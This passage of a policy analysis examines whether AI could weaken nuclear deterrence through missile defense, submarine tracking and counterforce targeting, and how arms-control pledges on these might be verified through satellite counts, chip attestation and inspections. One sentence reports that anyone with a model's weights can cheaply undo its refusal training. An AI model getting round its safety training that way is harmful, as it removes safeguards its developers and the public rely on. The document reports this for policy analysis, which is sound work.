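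The evidence supports Long and Green's account of what the United States attempted and Jervis's account of what it could have achieved. A rival weighing a promise of restraint would care about both. The Soviets had to plan for the possibility that American efforts would succeed, and they paid for mobile missiles, protected patrol areas and quieter submarines.

### Whether AI is more like missile defense or submarine tracking

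Orbital interceptors and seabed sensors are hard to hide, as were the defenses that the ABM Treaty limited. Software for finding submarines or launchers is easier to hide, as missile accuracy and submarine tracking were during the Cold War. When a country tested a missile in the open, a rival could see where the warhead landed but not where the engineers had aimed it. Similarly, a rival might learn that an AI model was good at analyzing sonar without learning whether a navy could use it to follow a submarine.

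AI would be harder to restrain than warhead accuracy was. Packard could stop work on a warhead with a memo because it was a single project that needed his approval. Companies improve general AI models for paying customers, and a model built for oceanography or medical imaging might also be good at picking out a submarine from background noise. A president could truthfully repeat Nixon's assurance that there was no current program, and commercial work might still produce the ability to find submarines.

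The White House learned of Laird's request for warhead money only afterward, although Nixon had given his word on the subject. This suggests another weakness of such promises, since a promise about AI would have to bind military services, intelligence agencies and companies, any of which might adapt a model for tracking without asking the president.

The history of submarine tracking is more encouraging for a rival. Soviet missile submarines became much harder to track once longer-range missiles let them stay near home, and Soviet engineers learned to build quieter attack submarines. But Moscow had years to make those changes, and spies inside the US Navy warned it. A state facing a software breakthrough might have neither the time nor the warning.

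## What could be banned, and how a rival could check

A rival can check a promise of restraint only if the promise covers something the rival can observe early enough to respond. The negotiators of the 1972 ABM Treaty chose large radars. No single object would serve the same purpose for AI, because missile defense, submarine tracking and counterforce targeting depend on different equipment, and some advances might need no new equipment.

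### What a rival could see

Missile defense is the easiest of the three to watch. However good AI becomes at designing interceptors, a shield against a major power would need thousands of them in orbit. Several governments track satellites, so a rival would soon know how many objects each launch had put there. SpaceX, which launches far more satellites than anyone else, put about 3,000 into orbit in 2025. At that pace, launching the 7,800 satellites in CBO's design would take more than two and a half years. Launching the roughly 58,000 interceptors needed to stop the missiles from three submarines would take about 19 years, or about two if a larger rocket raised the pace tenfold.

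A government could try to hide interceptors among commercial satellites, which look much the same from the ground. But it would have to test them against rockets in flight, and early-warning satellites can detect the rockets' exhaust.

To track submarines, a state would need seabed sensors, underwater drones, or perhaps satellites that detect wakes. A rival could watch the ships that lay seabed equipment, but oil companies, earthquake researchers and telephone companies lay similar equipment. Scientists have also turned ordinary fiber-optic cables into strings of microphones by sending laser pulses down them and measuring how sound disturbs the returning light. This needs only a new instrument at the shore end, though it usually works for no more than about 100 kilometers.

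The number of sensors needed depends on the area to be covered. If each could detect the sound of a missile submarine 10 kilometers away, it would cover about 314 square kilometers. The Bohai Sea, where Chinese submarines might shelter, would take about 250 sensors. The 30 million square kilometers of open ocean where American submarines can hide would take about 95,000, and a rival would notice that project long before it was finished. Covering the Bohai Sea might take months, although an intruder would have to lay the sensors in waters that China guards closely.

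Counterforce targeting would use radar satellites and drones to find mobile launchers, and missiles already in service to destroy them. A rival can count the satellites and record their pulses as they pass overhead. The finest detail that a radar can distinguish along its line of sight is

c / 2B,

where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the pulse. A pulse spanning 600 megahertz distinguishes objects about 25 centimeters apart, so a Chinese receiver on the ground could estimate how sharp American images are. It could not show what software does with them afterward.

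Finding a launcher also depends on how often satellites can view the area. A satellite in low orbit passes over about seven kilometers of ground a second. If its radar can look 700 kilometers to either side, about 90 evenly spread satellites could view any given place every ten minutes on average. More would be needed in practice, because a radar taking sharp images covers only a narrow strip at a time. But farmers, insurers and shipping companies also buy radar images, and the Finnish company ICEYE alone has launched more than fifty radar satellites.

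The breakout times below are rough estimates that assume the state has solved the scientific problems. Nobody has shown that this is possible for tracking submarines across an ocean.

| Capability | Equipment AI would still need | What a rival could see | Ordinary uses of similar equipment | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense | Thousands of interceptors in orbit | Launches, satellites, test flights | Communications satellites | Two years or more |
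| Submarine tracking | Seabed sensors, drones, perhaps satellites | Ships laying equipment, large new drone fleets | Ocean science, oil and gas, earthquake warning | Months for a small sea, many years for an ocean |
| Counterforce targeting | Radar satellites, drones | Numbers, orbits and radar pulses | Mapping floods, crops and sea ice | Days to months once the satellites are in orbit |

### Why civilian uses matter

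States have found it hard to limit weapons that resemble civilian equipment. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and judged how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian versions of each, which determines how closely monitors have to look. They also judged how widely armed forces and businesses use each technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

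By the early 1970s, American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles in silos from space rockets, and neither had many other uses. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit the missiles, using their own satellites to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are in use everywhere and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Examples include cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale.

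They class missile defense as easy to distinguish from civilian technology, because civilian radars do not come with interceptors, and as slow to build from civilian parts. But interceptors in orbit would also be space technology, which is harder to sort into civilian and military. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban antisatellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Moscow wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. This difficulty is a good reason to limit orbital interceptors before anyone has them, as the ABM Treaty did.

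Equipment for finding submarines and launchers is closer to the dead zone, where technologies are widely used and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe left sensors and computers out of their main study because these are not weapons in themselves, but they rate high-performance computers as having both traits. They expect efforts to limit military AI to fail for the same reasons. Only five of their technologies fall in the dead zone, so the prediction rests on few cases, and none of those cases offered states a benefit as large as protection from a disarming strike.

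Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. They admit that others can then respond only after the harm is done. That might be too late if the harm is a disarming strike. A rule about behavior would be more useful if it covered something a state does before a strike, such as following missile submarines in peacetime.

### Why software is the hard part

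A trained AI model is a file, so a navy could delete its submarine-tracking software in front of Chinese inspectors and keep a copy on a drive in a desk drawer. The inspectors could search every naval building in the country and still not prove that no copy was left.

The navy could also retrain a model built for a harmless purpose, such as oceanography. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo much of this training. A government would therefore have to show that its model was safe when it left the developer and that nobody had altered it since.

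An AI system with general research ability might discover a new way to detect submarines while working on ocean physics for climate scientists, even if nobody had asked it to. A treaty can name foreseeable technologies, but catching unexpected discoveries would require monitoring a whole research system, which Aarne and Petrie warned about. They add that this might become less hopeless than it sounds if AI running on monitored chips eventually did most of the research, though the monitoring would still be very intrusive.

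For missile defense, negotiators could borrow the approach of Agreed Statement D, which kept new kinds of defense off limits until both sides had agreed on them. A new interceptor has to be put somewhere before it can protect anything, but a new method for analyzing old recordings can be used without any visible deployment to ban.

A rival would also have to rule out secret data centers. The largest ones hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and satellites can see their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But a model for recognizing submarines might need only a thousand chips, which would fit inside an ordinary naval laboratory and, with cooling, use around 1.5 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes. Even a complete count of large data centers would therefore miss the kind of project a rival has most reason to fear.

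### Chips that report how they are used

Engineers could build some of the monitoring into AI chips. The basic technique, attestation, already exists. A manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs the fingerprint with the key. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program, without seeing the data.

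Aarne and Petrie's proposal adds a separate processor to monitor the AI chip, and a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. If states used the devices only to report on what the chips do, any state could stop reporting whenever it liked. The devices could instead block forbidden work, under rules that only the participating states together could change. A country that wanted to leave would then have to make new chips without the device, which would give the others time to react. This would be a stronger commitment than the ABM Treaty, which a party could leave with six months' notice.

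Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could design the device together and justify every choice, or include two processors, one from each side, and lock the device whenever the two disagree. Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with n devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

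1 − 0.999^n.

The chance of catching at least one tampered device is 63 percent if there are a thousand, but only about 10 percent if there are a hundred. Random checks would therefore work much better against a huge secret training project than against a small one. Aarne and Petrie also warn that tampering with a single device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

A deeper limit is that a chip can report which program it ran but not why. Aarne and Petrie concede that harm often depends on how people use a result, not on the calculation that produced it, and that it would be hard for a chip to determine even whether it was controlling a drone. A rule against submarine tracking would have the same problem, because picking a faint sound out of ocean noise takes much the same arithmetic whether the sound comes from a whale or a missile submarine.

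The technology is also immature. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chip can attest to its own work but not to that of many chips working together, and training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Rubin generation would extend the feature to a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia designed the feature to protect its customers' data, and a Chinese inspector who relied on it would have to trust keys that an American company had installed. Purely mathematical proofs would avoid this problem, but *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that Aarne and Petrie's device might take several years to develop.

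Companies have made more progress on showing where chips are. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by the Commerce Department. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks on advanced chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements.

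Location checks are meant to keep American chips out of China. To verify a promise of American restraint, China would have to check chips inside the United States, some of them in military data centers. Location checks could help China rule out a large secret data center if they covered nearly every chip, including older ones already in use, but they would not show what the chips were doing.

### What else inspectors would learn

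Monitors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off has prevented most arms control agreements. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had put agents on earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

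Coe and Vaynman express part of the problem mathematically. In a simplified form that leaves out the discount on future gains, a state can be trusted to keep an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds before the rival next looks, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for keeping the agreement, G is what the cheater would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

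Suppose S is 10, G is 100 and k is 1. If cheating has a 5 percent chance of succeeding between checks, the rival needs about a 37 percent chance of noticing it. At 10 percent, the rival needs an 89 percent chance. Above 11 percent, even perfect monitoring is not enough, because the cheater is too likely to finish first.

An orbital shield takes years to build, so a rival that checks every month can tolerate imperfect surveillance satellites. But a navy might finish submarine-tracking software within weeks of a breakthrough, and better monitoring might not be enough to discourage it from trying. If so, the remaining options are to make cheating less rewarding or the agreement more valuable.

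Inspections have worked when negotiators found ways to limit what inspectors could learn. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile plant in each country, with equipment that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, and points out that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are learning to interpret models' inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

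Testing the software directly would risk exposing military secrets. To learn whether an American model can find Chinese launchers, inspectors would have to run it on images of the launchers in their hiding places. If China supplied the images, it would reveal how it hides the launchers. If the inspectors used American images instead, China would learn how well American satellites can see. Special chips might one day run the test on secret data from both sides and reveal only whether the model passed, but even that result would tell Washington something about China's camouflage.

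Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects AI to make such checks harder. Analysts could use it to work out a laboratory's plans by combining harmless-looking records of chip use with data on power consumption, hiring and shipments. A government that feared this would release less data, giving its rival more doubts and a reason to demand more access. Daley wants inspected states to be able to check what monitors collect and keep, though he says it remains conjecture whether this could work against a hostile government.

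He adds that governments, not engineers, decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The two countries settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. Negotiators on AI could do something similar by limiting only things that are visible to satellites and leaving software unrestricted, but a rival would then need some other protection against software.

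### Ways to write the pledge

Orbital interceptors are the best candidate for a complete ban, because nobody has deployed them and rivals can count satellites. The United States could keep its 44 ground-based interceptors for use against North Korea, but it would have to abandon the most expensive part of Golden Dome. A ban on submarine tracking would work much less well, because navies would insist on keeping sensors for finding attack submarines.

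A ban on tests could stop a capability earlier. Few governments would rely on an orbital interceptor that had never hit a rocket in flight, and the Pentagon plans the first major test of Golden Dome for the end of 2028. A test ban would come late for ground- and sea-based defenses, since an American ship shot down a target representing a long-range missile in 2020. It would also do little to limit submarine tracking, because a navy can practice on its own submarines and call it routine training.

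A cap on numbers is more flexible. According to the American Physical Society's figures, about 1,600 orbital interceptors could stop one North Korean missile at a time but would make little difference against Russia or China. However, a country with 1,600 in orbit would have a proven design, a production line and trained crews, so it could build past the limit faster than a country that had none.

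Equal caps on seabed sensors would leave American submarines almost as safe as before but Chinese ones exposed. A thousand sensors, each covering 314 square kilometers, could monitor an area almost four times the size of the Bohai Sea but only about 1 percent of the ocean where American submarines can hide.

Protected zones near China and Russia could allow for this difference in geography. They would resemble the submarine sanctuaries proposed during the Cold War, but would also be closed to sensors and drones. Each country could patrol its own zone, so it would not have to rely entirely on American assurances. The Bohai Sea would be a fairly easy place to start, because China already controls most of it. The South China Sea would be far harder, because several countries claim parts of it and agreeing to a zone there would make Washington appear to accept China's claims.

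A zone would also help the United States find China's missile submarines if it broke the agreement, because it would know that most of them were in one small area. Zones would therefore have to be large, and China would need to keep the ability to defend them.

Another option is to leave the rival free to strengthen its own forces. The rival would not need to inspect anything, because it would know what it had built. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, more missiles and better decoys reduce G, since a new way of finding or stopping missiles gains less against a larger force. If G fell from 100 to 50 in the earlier example, and cheating had an 11 percent chance of success, the rival would need only a 38 percent chance of noticing it instead of certainty. This is the only one of these designs that offers much protection against a software breakthrough that no outsider has seen.

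More weapons would not be enough by themselves, though. In the example that combined submarine tracking with interception, a rival with three submarines at sea had about a 3 percent chance of landing at least one warhead. Five submarines would raise that to about 6 percent, and putting three warheads on each missile as well would raise it to about 14 percent. If the attacker gave up interception, a rival with five submarines would have a 41 percent chance, however few warheads they carried. A ban on orbital interceptors would therefore make a rival's own efforts much more worthwhile.

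This approach conflicts with the Trump administration's desire for a nuclear treaty that includes China. A low limit on Chinese warheads would remove China's best protection against American technology, so China would have good reason to refuse it unless the United States also accepted limits on its defenses. A larger Chinese arsenal would also be dangerous, because India would probably respond, and Pakistan would then respond to India.

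Daley proposes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would announce very large AI training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither would have to stop, but both would get time to prepare. He admits that a leading country that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to join. Monitors would also have to detect a secret run before it finished for the warning to be useful. Even then, the agreement would not cover a small model trained to find submarines.

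### What governments have already promised

Existing pledges mostly concern a different danger, that a machine might decide to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of decisions to use them. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should retain control over such decisions. Neither government defined control or offered a way to check it. The United States could keep this promise while using AI to find every Chinese missile submarine, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

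The United Nations has not gone much further. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI but restricted both to nonmilitary matters. Later that year it adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and communications, which the United States and Russia voted against. The resolution concerns the systems that carry launch orders, so a state could comply with it and still build tools for finding or stopping a rival's missiles.

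The five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without agreement in May 2026. In Shenzhen that November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could cover AI capabilities that would neutralize rivals' nuclear deterrents.

Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project that month to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and a range of American leaders might accept. It says governments readily reject the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitments against it. It doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers, but thinks concern about military AI could create an opening for smaller measures.

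Perry World House argues that fast progress in AI is less of an obstacle to an agreement than people suppose, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. An agreement signed now would apply while governments were still working out how to use the technology. This is probably true of drone fleets and orbital interceptors, which need new crews and tactics. The argument is weaker for software that existing analysts could install on their own computers.

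No agreement in force specifically limits missile defense, submarine tracking or counterforce targeting. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors. New START's ban on converting missile launchers to hold interceptors ended when the treaty expired.
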